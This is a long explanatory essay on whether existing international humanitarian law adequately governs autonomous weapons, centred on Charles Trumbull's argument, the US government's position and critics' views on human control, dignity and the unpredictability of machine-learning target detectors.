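# Is existing law enough for autonomous weapons? Charles Trumbull's view and its critics

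## What does Trumbull argue, and how close is he to the US government?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used some for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, for example, fires at incoming missiles on its own, faster and more accurately than any human gunner could. South Korea's SGR A-1 sentry gun, on the border with North Korea, falls just short of the definition because it finds and tracks possible targets but needs a person to give the order to fire. Better sensors and machine learning now let engineers build weapons that search a wide area for tanks or other targets, and governments disagree about whether existing law is enough to govern them.

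The debate over autonomous weapons takes place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. Informal talks began after the campaign group Human Rights Watch published a report on the weapons in 2012, and in 2016 the members set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to continue them. Campaigners and a growing number of states want a ban or new international rules. Most major military powers say that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, can already regulate these weapons. Charles Trumbull's *Autonomous Weapons* (2020), a 78-page article in the Emory International Law Review, defends that position in legal detail.

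Trumbull worked at the US State Department from 2008 to 2024, most of that time as a lawyer in its Office of the Legal Adviser. According to his CV, he was deputy head of the US delegation to the CCW while posted to Geneva between 2020 and 2023, and he has taught law at the University of South Carolina since 2024. He published the 2020 article while still in government but in a personal capacity, according to *Autonomous Weapons Under International Humanitarian Law*, The Regulatory Review's summary of the article.

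### The rules the dispute turns on

Three rules of IHL govern every attack. *Distinction* requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Whether an object is a military objective can change with the circumstances. Trumbull explains in *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), a short piece for weapons designers, that a tank qualifies by its nature, while a bridge or a cell phone tower qualifies only while it contributes to the enemy's military action and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage. *Proportionality* forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The rule of *precautions* requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify targets and spare civilians, for instance by giving a warning or choosing a smaller munition.

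The words "expected" and "feasible" limit the legal test to what the attacker could foresee and could do, so an attack that kills civilians by mistake may still be lawful.

All three rules appear in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that codifies much of IHL. The United States is not a party to it, though distinction and proportionality still bind it as customary law. Article 36 of the treaty also requires a *weapons review*, in which a state that develops or acquires a new weapon determines whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States carries out such reviews as a matter of policy, as Trumbull notes in *Considering a Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons* (2024), an article about a possible treaty. A weapon fails any review if it is of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering or is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that nobody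 could use it in a way that complies with distinction and proportionality.

### The argument in five premises

Trumbull's case for existing law rests on five claims.

1. IHL does not ban autonomous weapons as such. When lawyers ask whether a weapon is inherently unlawful, they look mainly at its design and less at its effects in one particular scenario. Nothing about autonomy by itself makes a weapon indiscriminate or needlessly cruel, and engineers can design autonomous weapons to avoid both faults.

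2. IHL binds people. Its obligations fall on humans and, in Trumbull's words, "cannot be delegated to machines". If a weapon picks a target that a soldier would once have picked, the law still applies to the people behind the weapon. Responsibility shifts from the soldier holding a gun towards those who develop and deploy the system.

3. The test is whether the human decision to deploy the weapon was reasonable on the information available at the time. Hindsight does not count, and a single situation usually leaves a commander several acceptable choices.

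4. Where someone deliberately sends a weapon against civilians, the violation is plain whatever the technology. Where nobody intended the harm, Trumbull proposes that a violation requires recklessness by a human being. In criminal law that usually means knowingly running a serious and unjustified risk, which is more than carelessness. To tell a reckless commander from a merely unlucky one, he would look to norms of professional behaviour and national rules of engagement, which states have yet to develop for these weapons.

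5. State responsibility and non-binding good practice fill what remains. A state can answer for unlawful harm where it is hard to pin the harm on an individual. To make the weapons more reliable, states should agree on good practices for quality control, testing, failsafe measures and training. Trumbull thinks a universal testing standard impractical, because states disclose little about their weapons reviews and would struggle to coordinate.

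Much of the argument depends on the second premise, which is also the least controversial. The GGE adopted it by consensus in 2019, and its draft *Rolling Text* (2025), the working document for a possible agreement, repeats that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to armed conflict and individuals, "not on machines".

It also explains why Trumbull can set aside a question that takes up much of the popular debate, namely whether future weapons could make the legal judgments that IHL requires of humans. He calls that question "technical and speculative" and does not try to answer it. Others treat it as decisive. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, for example, says lawful use depends on whether the machine can understand context and tell combatants from civilians. On Trumbull's reading, a weapon does not need to understand the law, as long as a person who does understand it can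 reasonably expect the weapon to hit lawful targets.

Trumbull envisages "fully autonomous weapons" that would one day assess for themselves what is a military objective. A commander who sends out such a weapon can act reasonably only if she has grounds to think that it makes those assessments well. So even if the weapon's competence is not itself a legal requirement, the commander must know something about it.

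### The difficulties he admits

Trumbull admits in the article's opening pages that technology is outpacing the "more glacial evolution" of IHL and that machine learning will test current interpretations of the rules. The Regulatory Review reports three more specific problems, all of which challenge the third and fourth premises.

An autonomous weapon that learns from its surroundings may act differently in the field than it did in tests, sometimes in ways nobody foresaw. This unpredictability weakens the link between the commander's decision and the death that follows. It also weakens the weapons review, because reviewers depend on a weapon behaving consistently. Trumbull answers that a degree of unpredictability does not make a weapon unlawful.

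Trumbull also raises what he calls the "distributed knowledge problem". The reasonableness test depends on what information the commander had, but with an autonomous weapon the relevant information is scattered among programmers, testers, intelligence units, weather forecasters and the weapon's own sensors. Suppose a tester knows that the sensor performs badly in fog and a forecaster knows that fog is coming, but the commander knows neither. Each may have acted sensibly, and the strike still goes wrong. Trumbull accepts that this will make it hard to assign responsibility to individuals, but he denies that it must produce an accountability gap, where a weapon causes unlawful harm and no person can be held legally responsible.

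The last problem is the lack of a settled standard. Lawyers judge a commander's decision by asking what other commanders would have done in the same conditions, and few commanders have enough experience with these weapons to say. Trumbull expects a standard to come from practice, but the first commanders to use a new kind of weapon will have little to measure their decisions against, and so will anyone who later has to decide whether they were reckless. The claim that existing law can regulate these weapons therefore depends on states working out how to apply it.

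### The US position, point by point

The United States reached the same conclusion before Trumbull published. Its working paper *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) called the law of war a "robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons. Trumbull held State Department posts from 2011 to 2013 and from 2016 to 2019 that included service on the CCW delegation, so it is unsurprising that his article closely resembles the government's papers.

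The likeness is closest on the sufficiency of existing law. *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), another US working paper, starts from the same premise that duties fall on combatants and parties to a conflict rather than on machines. It then works through three ways of using autonomy:

- An operator fires a missile at an enemy air-defence system that she has identified, and the missile's sensors guide it there. The legal analysis hardly differs from that for an unguided weapon.
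- A computer advises the operator that something is a target. Whether she may rely on the advice depends on how often the system mistakes civilian objects for military ones, on what other information she has, and on how urgent the decision is. With frequent false alarms, contrary evidence and no hurry, she should look further before striking.
- A commander activates a weapon that will engage targets she does not yet know about, such as incoming rockets.

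The dispute is mainly about the last case. In the US view, the commander respects distinction if she intends to hit only potential military objectives and the weapon picks them out reliably enough. She respects proportionality if she judges that the risk to civilians from activating the weapon is not excessive. She must also take other feasible precautions, such as warnings, monitoring or rounds that destroy themselves in flight. The paper compares using such a weapon to laying anti-tank mines, which a commander may lawfully do without knowing which tank will set them off.

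The reasoning works well for incoming rockets, which civilians do not own. It is less informative about targets whose status depends on circumstances, such as the bridge and the cell phone tower, because those require both a reliable sensor and somebody who knows what is happening around the target.

Trumbull and the US government use different terms for how to judge the humans involved. The 2019 US paper refers to good faith and "due regard" for civilians, which it measures by the general practice of states and the common standards of the military profession. That measure is close to Trumbull's professional norms. But due regard is a standard for conducting attacks, whereas Trumbull uses recklessness as a threshold for finding a violation after an attack has gone wrong. He commits himself to more on this point than the working papers do.

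Trumbull is also more open than the US government about problems with accountability. In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), the United States argued that the lack of manual control does not create an accountability gap, because machines are "not intervening moral agents" and people remain responsible for their decisions to use force. The US submission to the UN Secretary-General (2024) goes further and suggests that automatic logs could make investigations easier than they are now. It also relies on state responsibility, as Trumbull does. The government treats the division of duties among people in a chain of command as ordinary military organisation, but Trumbull sees it as a source of trouble when knowledge is spread as widely as the duties.

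The US also argues that smarter weapons may spare civilians. It devoted a 2018 working paper to this argument, *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The 2024 submission lists some ways this could work: combining data from several sensors to identify a target more accurately, choosing an aim point and angle of attack instead of striking a target as a whole, and giving commanders time to wait before they respond to a threat. On this view, new bans would leave armies with "dumb" weapons that endanger civilians more. The 2019 paper raises the possibility that IHL could sometimes call for using an autonomous weapon as a precaution. In his opening pages, Trumbull attributes a milder claim to states, that such weapons may discriminate better than existing ones. The 2024 submission describes mechanisms but gives no casualty figures, so the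 benefit is a reasonable expectation about well-made weapons, and it depends on how armed forces use them.

Washington's best-known disagreement with its critics is over the phrase *meaningful human control*. Many states want a rule requiring it, meaning that people should keep real control over each attack, though its exact content is disputed. The United States prefers *appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force*, a phrase from Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, which the department issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. The 2018 paper on human-machine interaction explains this preference. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever the computer recommends a strike has full control of the weapon but exercises almost no judgment. Conversely, a system that takes control away from a person can carry out that person's intentions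 better, as when an aircraft's computer pulls the plane up just before it would hit the ground.

The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The United States says that the right level of judgment varies with the weapon, the setting and even the function, and that the directive reflects a deliberate decision to permit weapons programmed to make targeting "decisions". The directive does require senior officials, with certain exceptions, to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. It also requires the department to test the weapon under realistic conditions and train its operators. But these requirements are department policy, which the department can rewrite. A revision ordered in June 2026 had not yet shown its effect by November, when *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on legal controls for AI systems, gave "appropriate levels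 of human judgment" as the US standard. Trumbull used the government's vocabulary in 2020 when he described "human judgment and decision-making over the use of force" as the focus of IHL.

Trumbull was, if anything, slightly quicker than his employer, the US government, to support international good practices. In 2018 the United States opposed new international standards and attempts to codify best practices, because technical change might soon make them obsolete. In 2020 Trumbull recommended that states draw up non-binding good practices. In 2022 the United States and five allies proposed a set of "principles and good practices" to the GGE, and in 2023 the United States and six other states sponsored draft articles on how IHL applies to autonomous weapons. Under those articles, states must not design such weapons to target civilians, to cause invariably excessive civilian harm, or to conduct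 engagements for which commanders and operators would not be responsible. By 2024 the draft had ten sponsors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2024).

In its 2024 submission, the United States said that the time was not right to negotiate a legally binding instrument, and that states should first clarify existing law and then see whether gaps remain. Trumbull, who had left government by then, wrote the same year that Washington would almost certainly insist on a non-binding text, but urged it to help shape a treaty anyway.

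### Who has answered him

Published rebuttals that name Trumbull are hard to find. Later writers typically treat his article as *Warfare* does, listing it in the references without discussing it in the text. Most critics address the position he shares with governments and other lawyers, which predates his article. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, defended it against Human Rights Watch. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, called proposals to prohibit the weapons as such "misguided". More recent defenders include Wood (2026), who argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that critics misunderstand what distinction requires.

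Some of the best-known criticism therefore addresses his argument only indirectly. Human Rights Watch (2016) disputed the claim that fully autonomous weapons could eventually comply with distinction and proportionality, and complained that its opponents rely on speculation about future technology. In his article four years later, Trumbull makes no such prediction, because he holds that the commander, rather than the weapon, must comply.

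Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic make a later argument that is more relevant to Trumbull. In *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2021), they criticize states that consider existing IHL adequate. They argue that the disagreement among states over its adequacy is evidence of dangerous confusion about how the law applies, and that a treaty should clear it up. Trumbull is not their target, but the argument should concern him because his tests of reasonableness and recklessness depend on professional norms that states have yet to develop, and states that read the law differently may develop different norms.

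## Must a human being make each decision to kill?

Two objections to autonomous weapons concern the lack of a human decision to kill. According to the control argument, a person has to understand and direct each attack, because otherwise nobody can ensure it is lawful. Better sensors, tighter limits on where a weapon operates or a supervisor with an abort button could in principle meet that demand. According to the dignity argument, a machine should not determine who dies even if it never makes a mistake, so improving the machine would not help. The control argument is more directly relevant to Trumbull's case, which is about IHL.

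### What "meaningful human control" requires

In 2013 the organisation Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on weapons reviews, began circulating papers that called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. The law scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, traces the phrase's influence to a briefing paper for a CCW experts' meeting in 2014. The organisation Article 36 started from two premises. It held that a machine applying force without any human control is unacceptable. It also held that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts her, without understanding why, does not really control anything. By 2016 it had arrived at four elements:

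- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use
- timely human judgment and action, with the potential to intervene in time
- accountability to a certain standard

Crootof compares the lists that other groups drew up. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, another campaign group, wanted the commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area", time to deliberate about the target, and a way to call off the attack quickly. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, asked only for informed and conscious decisions, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, a properly tested weapon and trained operators. The Phalanx gun could pass the think tank's test but would probably fail the campaigners', because nobody has time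 to deliberate about an incoming missile.

States can endorse the phrase "meaningful human control" and still disagree about what it forbids. One state might require a person to approve every action a weapon takes, another might require only that a person can veto an action, and a third might regard the original programming as enough control. Some campaigners define autonomous weapons as those that operate without meaningful human control, so by their definition no autonomous weapon can be under such control.

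At a CCW meeting in 2015, several states called the concept of human control vague, subjective and unclear. The United States also considers it misleading, so it prefers to speak of human judgment. It regards control as only one means of complying with the law. Delegations to the GGE disagreed sharply again at the session that ended in March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

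Vagueness is the weakest of these complaints. IHL already forbids "excessive" civilian harm and requires "feasible" precautions, and Trumbull's own test is whether a commander acted reasonably. Anyone who trusts commanders to apply those words has little reason to reject another term as imprecise. Trumbull also does not seem to object to the word "control". He ends his 2025 piece in Articles of War by calling "human judgment or control over the use of force" critical to the lawful use of these weapons.

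Crootof sees some advantage in leaving "meaningful human control" vague, because states often agree on a principle first and work out its content later. But she wants existing IHL to be the minimum. Meaningful human control could add to the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions, but nobody should read it in a way that conflicts with them or weakens the protection they give. This limit matters because more human control does not always make people safer. In cyber defence, for example, she thinks waiting for a human to approve every action would be dangerous. Trumbull already accepts existing IHL as the minimum, so his dispute with the campaigners is about what the law should require beyond that.

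### One attack or many?

If people must control each individual attack, the scope of that duty depends heavily on what counts as one attack. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", but does not specify where one attack ends and the next begins.

Trumbull gives a good test case in Articles of War: a weapon loiters for 24 hours over a 100-square-mile grid, with instructions to find and destroy enemy tanks. Civilians are unlikely to be near a tank in an open field where fighting is under way, but a strike on the same tank in a city street may kill many of them. The commander may not know at launch where the weapon will strike, and if nobody is monitoring it, nobody will notice the civilians beforehand.

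If the launch and everything that follows count as a single attack, the commander makes one judgment in advance, weighing all the tanks she hopes to destroy against all the civilians she expects to harm over the day. But destroying ten tanks in empty fields might then seem to outweigh the harm from hitting an eleventh beside a crowded market, even though no commander could lawfully have ordered that last strike by itself. Additional Protocol I also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive, but this duty does little good if nobody is monitoring the attack.

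If instead every strike is a separate attack, then by the nineteenth hour a strike can take place even though no one has made a judgement about that tank, on that road, at that time. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, made this point in 2018, arguing that the user of an autonomous weapon knows only the target's technical signature, an area and a window of time, and so does not apply her intent to "each specific attack".

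Kevin Jon Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies that the ICRC's standard would rule out weapons and tactics that militaries have used for decades. After a sonar contact, a helicopter can drop a Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, which then seeks out any submarine within range. The Cold War CAPTOR mine used acoustic signatures to tell Soviet submarines from friendly ones and fired a torpedo at any Soviet submarine that came close enough. Soldiers firing a barrage cover an area without aiming at anyone in particular.

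These examples show that a commander can sometimes judge many possible strikes at once, but not that she can do so over a city. Few civilians travel by submarine, so the people who laid a CAPTOR mine could foresee what it would hit and who would be nearby. Whether the tank search is lawful likewise depends more on what the commander can foresee when she launches the weapon than on where lawyers draw the boundary of an "attack".

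The treaty does limit how broadly an attacker can define the unit. It forbids bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as one. Its drafters had area bombing in mind, which differs from a weapon attacking tanks one by one, but the rule at least bars an attacker from treating a whole town as a single target.

Trumbull uses the tank search to illustrate a problem with proportionality and does not ask how many attacks it contains. His wording suggests that by "attack" he means the strike, since he writes of uncertainty about "the timing and location of an attack" that may come hours or days after activation. But he relies on the commander's judgment at launch, so he asks whether she has limited the weapon's time, area and explosive power enough to be confident about what it will do later. Over empty desert she might let it search all day, while over a city she might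 have to shrink the grid, shorten the search or keep someone watching. The ICRC has similarly proposed legal limits on the duration, area and scale of use, but Trumbull thinks the right limits depend on the weapon and the setting.

### Can a commander hand over the duty to judge?

The philosopher Peter Asaro took a stricter view in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published in *New technologies and warfare*, a 2012 issue of the ICRC's journal. He argues that distinction, proportionality and military necessity all require someone to interpret a situation, so IHL presupposes human judgment even where no treaty article mentions it. He finds a similar assumption in human rights law, because a state may take a life only under narrow conditions and a person has to consider whether those conditions hold.

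Asaro infers that human judgment is part of what makes a killing lawful, as well as a way to get the facts right. He writes, "Justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes." He concludes that states and soldiers must not let a machine initiate lethal force unless a human has determined in each case that the force is legitimate. In his view, making the machine more accurate would not change this, because it still could not judge.

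Trumbull agrees with much of this. He too writes that the law requires context-specific judgments, and the ICRC (2026) likewise treats the three targeting rules as dependent on context. He also accepts that nobody can delegate those duties to a machine. But he rejects the phrase "in each and every case". In Articles of War he says that armed forces delegate functions to autonomous weapons, such as selecting, verifying and engaging targets, while the legal obligations stay with people. On this view, a commander who launches the tank-hunter still has those obligations, much as an officer who relies on radar remains answerable for the order to fire.

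Whether that distinction works depends on the task. Telling a tank from a tractor may require little more than recognition. Heller makes the same point about soldiers in uniform, whom the enemy may generally target regardless of their intentions. Proportionality is harder to split into a task and a duty, because someone has to weigh the value of destroying the tank against the likely civilian deaths around it. A commander who has picked a place without civilians has already done this weighing, but otherwise it is left to the weapon or not done at all. Trumbull could reply that she may rely on a weapon that estimates civilian harm well, but she would still have to decide in advance how much harm is too much, for tanks and streets she has not seen. Asaro therefore asks for too much when he demands a fresh judgment every time, but his argument is persuasive wherever the target's surroundings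 could change whether the attack is proportionate.

### Would a human judge do any better?

Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, thinks that meaningful human control requires abilities that people do not have. People who supervise automated systems tend to trust them too much, especially when time is short, and neither expertise nor warnings prevent this. They can also trust them too little, as in 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after disregarding data from their own combat system showing that the plane was climbing. In a realistic simulation, naval officers who had to assess approaching aircraft gave more weight to evidence that supported their conclusions, and experienced officers did no better than trainees. Heller expects faster combat and swarms of weapons to make these problems worse.

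Trumbull would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". Before a battle, people would choose a lawful class of targets and satisfy themselves that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as human soldiers. They have time to think then, and are less likely to be tired, frightened or angry.

The evidence on trust is more mixed than Heller's account suggests. Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, cite an experiment in which members of the public trusted highly trained humans more than highly trained AI. In another experiment they cite, national security experts were less willing to start military action when AI rather than human analysts had done the intelligence work. Even if Heller is right that a harried operator makes a poor safeguard, certification does not solve the problem in the tank search. Calm people at headquarters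 can establish that the weapon recognises tanks, but they cannot know the evening before whether the tank will be next to a bus queue.

### The dignity argument

Everything so far assumes that the human is there to keep attacks lawful. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wanted a human to decide even if a machine would be more accurate. His argument has four steps:

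1. The decision to kill is so grave that a human being should make it afresh each time.
2. A machine has neither morality nor mortality, so it cannot do justice to the gravity of that decision.
3. To let a machine determine whether to use force against a person is to treat that person as "an object eligible for mechanized targeting". The victim cannot appeal to the humanity of the enemy, even in vain.
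4. The right to life includes a right to a life with dignity, which such treatment violates.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that includes Human Rights Watch, states the third step more bluntly, saying that these weapons reduce people to "data points".

Landmines are a difficult case for this argument. A mine cannot understand the value of life, and the soldier who laid it may be far away when it explodes. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, but mainly because they keep maiming civilians long after a war. Anti-tank mines remain lawful. If a machine's inability to understand the value of life degrades its victims, then anti-tank mines have degraded tank crews for about a century, yet hardly anyone has objected to them for that reason.

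Artillery raises the same difficulty. Heller points out that gunners who use radar to fire back at enemy guns never see the people they kill, and neither does the crew of a bomber at 25,000 feet. A supporter of Heyns's view can answer that the gunner at least chose where and when to fire. Heller responds that a human also chose what the autonomous weapon would attack. The weapon carries out rules that people gave it, so he thinks it is a mistake to say that the machine "decides" to kill.

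A human decision to kill makes respect for the victim possible but does not guarantee it. A soldier who shoots an enemy out of hatred satisfies the demand for a human decision, yet he denies his victim's worth more thoroughly than any machine could. Heller cites the legal scholar Jens David Ohlin, who notes that a machine would kill without racial or religious prejudice, and Duncan MacIntosh, who suggests that it might be worse to be killed by someone who could show pity but refuses to.

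Heller concedes that he cannot refute someone who believes death by machine is so degrading that preventing it matters more than preventing mistaken killings. But anyone who holds this view has to accept more civilian deaths, and few people do. Even Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who considers these weapons evil in themselves, grants that there would be a strong case for using them if they killed fewer noncombatants than human troops do.

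### The freedom not to shoot

Shany and Shereshevsky look for a version of the dignity argument that withstands these objections. They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons can obey IHL at least as well as soldiers. But IHL, they argue, permits soldiers to attack lawful targets and never obliges them to. They retell a story of George Orwell's from the Spanish Civil War, which they take from the philosopher Michael Walzer. An enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers, and Orwell did not feel like shooting him. A weapon programmed to attack every lawful target would have fired. Shany and Shereshevsky fear that armies using many such weapons might end up applying all the force the law allows, all the time.

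They care about the ability to choose, whether or not compassion motivates the choice. A soldier might hold his fire on a whim, and the person in his sights can hope that he will. This view accounts for the angry soldier fairly well, because he too could have chosen differently.

The argument is weaker for artillery. A gunner shelling a map square never sees the people he might have spared, and a commander who sends out a weapon to hunt tanks could have chosen not to send it. Shany and Shereshevsky reply in effect that the choice must remain open while the weapon is engaging its target, but nobody has that choice once a shell is in flight either. Their argument is most convincing for small drones that hunt individual people, whom a soldier might otherwise have seen and spared, and it has little bearing on tanks destroyed from the air.

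They also accept that a large enough reduction in suffering could override the argument, and that a weapon that sometimes held back as humans do would weaken it. They do not extend it to software that only recommends targets, because the soldier remains formally free to refuse. That exemption seems too generous, since a soldier who approves every recommendation leaves the people targeted with little more hope of being spared than a machine would.

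### Does existing law protect dignity?

Some campaigners, including Human Rights Watch, use the Martens clause to give the dignity argument a legal basis. The clause is named after a Russian diplomat and first appeared in a treaty of 1899. Under its modern version, in Additional Protocol I, civilians and combatants in cases not covered by a treaty keep the protection of established custom, the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". The campaigners argue that no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, that killing by machine offends humanity and the public conscience, and that the law therefore already condemns it.

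The clause can only fill a gap, and Trumbull denies that there is one, because the ordinary rules of IHL apply to these weapons as they do to others. Lawyers also disagree about how much weight the clause carries. Shany and Shereshevsky give it some, but they concede that it is difficult to call autonomous weapons illegal under IHL as it stands. They note that in 2009 the ICRC tried to derive from general principles a duty to use the least harmful means even against lawful targets, but important states and commentators largely rejected the attempt. They also worry that if humanitarian lawyers stretch the principle of humanity, governments will stretch military necessity in return.

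Shany and Shereshevsky would prefer a new rule, but without one they turn to human rights law. In war, IHL usually takes precedence over human rights law because it is more specialised. But IHL does not address whether killing by machine violates dignity, just as it barely addresses data protection, and they suggest that human rights law can fill such gaps. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, on which both Heyns and Shany then sat, gave this idea some support. It said that states should not put into operation autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" unless they have established that using them conforms with the right to life. The committee left open whether any such weapon could meet that condition, and Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that states may not accept their reading.

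They do not address Trumbull, but they raise a possibility that his article leaves aside, which is that another body of existing law may demand more than IHL does. Trumbull asks whether IHL can regulate autonomous weapons. They grant, at least for argument's sake, that an autonomous weapon could comply with IHL. On their approach, a state that wanted to use such a weapon would have to show, perhaps in its weapons review, that better compliance with IHL makes up for the loss of human choice.

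## Can a commander lawfully use a weapon whose behaviour is hard to predict or explain?

Trumbull's reasonableness test depends on what a commander can expect her weapon to do. She can often predict this easily for older weapons, because engineers chose the rules those weapons follow. Some anti-missile systems, for example, pick their targets by speed and heading. Newer weapons increasingly recognise targets through machine learning, in which software derives the rules from example images. The commander then relies on test results, which may not be enough to predict what the weapon will do.

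### Why a trained system fails in new conditions

To build a tank detector, engineers give software many labelled pictures and adjust it until its answers match the labels. The software learns whatever distinguishes tanks from other things in those pictures, which may be the shape of the turret or something incidental, such as muddy ground that happens to appear in the tank pictures. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) explains that engineers commonly split one collection at random, using one part for training and the other for testing. A high score therefore shows that the software can handle more pictures of the same kind, but it is weak evidence that the software will work in another country or season.

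Researchers call such a change in conditions a domain shift, and it can reduce a system's accuracy. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO trained a detector on 360 photographs of military vehicles without camouflage. They used a measure that combines naming a vehicle correctly with locating it precisely. The detector scored 86.6 out of 100 on new photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles, but only 56.8 on camouflaged ones. The camouflaged vehicles were mostly photographed close up from the ground and generally remained visible, so the main difficulty was telling similar types apart.

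Engineers can prepare for a change they foresee, but an enemy will prefer camouflage they did not anticipate. When the TNO team used an image generator to add artificial camouflage to some training pictures, the score on camouflaged vehicles recovered to 69.9. The improvement came from foliage and netting. The score on multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised military covering that the generator imitated poorly, did not improve and may have fallen slightly.

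Performance also depends on location. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, report that software trained to find vehicles in aerial images of one region often does badly in another, where the roads, vehicles, lighting and camera angles differ. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested eight publicly available families of detectors on new footage from military sites in France and Norway. Although the task was only to find people and vehicles, the best average precision was close to 30 percent. The researchers put tanks and family cars in the same class, so they did not test whether the detectors could tell them apart, which is the distinction that matters most in law.

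These scores show that an accuracy figure is reliable only for conditions like those of the test. They do not show how accurate real weapons are, because an army would train its own detector on better data. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on how models can estimate their own uncertainty, points out that models can be overconfident about inputs unlike their training data. Programming a weapon to hold fire when its confidence is low would therefore be of limited help.

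### Why opacity is a different problem

Even the people who build a trained system cannot always explain why it gives a particular answer. Its rules consist of a huge number of numerical settings, and engineers usually cannot identify which ones represent a feature such as a turret.

A system can be opaque and still predictable. If a detector has recognised the same model of tank thousands of times in the same desert, a commander can expect it to keep doing so there, even if nobody knows how it works. Conversely, a landmine's mechanism is easy to explain, but the soldier who lays one cannot predict who will step on it.

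The targeting rules concern what an attack is expected to do, so using a weapon that is hard to explain does not in itself break them. But explanations help people predict how a weapon will behave in conditions they have not tested. Engineers who knew that a detector relied on the outline of the gun barrel, for example, could guess that netting would confuse it without having to test it. The law professor Russell Buchan (2026) similarly writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that when a weapon distinguishes well between combatants and civilians in tests, its success may be "more luck than judgement" unless there is a sound technical explanation for it.

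### What changes if the weapon keeps learning

Software that stays fixed after training can become outdated. Colijn and Podar give the example of an army that changes its uniforms, which makes a system trained on the old ones worse at recognising that army's soldiers. A weapon that kept learning in the field might adapt, but its software would then differ from the version the testers examined.

Trumbull raised this problem in 2020 and later, in Articles of War, called it an additional layer of uncertainty. It is more serious for his position than ordinary domain shift, because testers can take a fixed detector to a new region and measure its errors there. If a weapon changes after launch, the commander has to forecast the behaviour of a version that does not yet exist.

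### Does unpredictability make the weapon unlawful?

Critics can turn these technical problems into a legal objection in three steps:

1. The targeting rules require a forecast. To comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions, a commander must estimate what the weapon will strike, how many civilians will be nearby and which measures would reduce the harm.
2. She cannot make that forecast if the weapon may behave differently in unfamiliar conditions or change through its own learning.
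3. Without a forecast, nobody can judge whether her decision was reasonable, so Trumbull's test has nothing to work on.

According to Wood, Alexander Blanchard and Mariarosaria Taddeo argue that autonomous weapons are inherently unpredictable and so cannot count as discriminate. The ICRC, more narrowly, wants to prohibit those autonomous weapons whose "functioning and effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted or explained".

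The third step is the weakest. A commander who has no forecast knows it, and that can count against her in law. In Articles of War, Trumbull says that the law judges combatants on the information they have "or reasonably should have". He also notes that Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks when there is doubt about a target's status. If a commander sends a weapon into a town when nobody has tested it in towns, she has acted unreasonably, so the reasonableness test works well enough in that case.

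The second step is too sweeping, because forecasts can be better or worse, and a commander does not need to know which tank the weapon will hit. The objection is more persuasive as a practical worry that she may not realise how poor her forecast is. For example, she may read in the manual that the weapon is 99 percent accurate without learning that it was tested only in summer.

### Can a weapons review fill the gap?

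The weapons review is supposed to give commanders this kind of information, but reviewers face the same difficulty at an earlier stage. They must decide whether a weapon can be used lawfully, partly from test results that may not hold in the field. An enemy can also try to make those results misleading. Buchan mentions that an enemy could alter a school bus so that the software classifies it as a military transport vehicle.

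Buchan proposes that reviewers attach conditions to their approval. He imagines an unmanned vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. A reviewer could approve the vehicle and give commanders a checklist so that they use it only in conditions where it is accurate. For a weapon that is harder to understand, the reviewer could allow only defensive use, restrict it to stable and predictable environments or require direct human control throughout. If none of these restrictions is enough, the state must not deploy the weapon.

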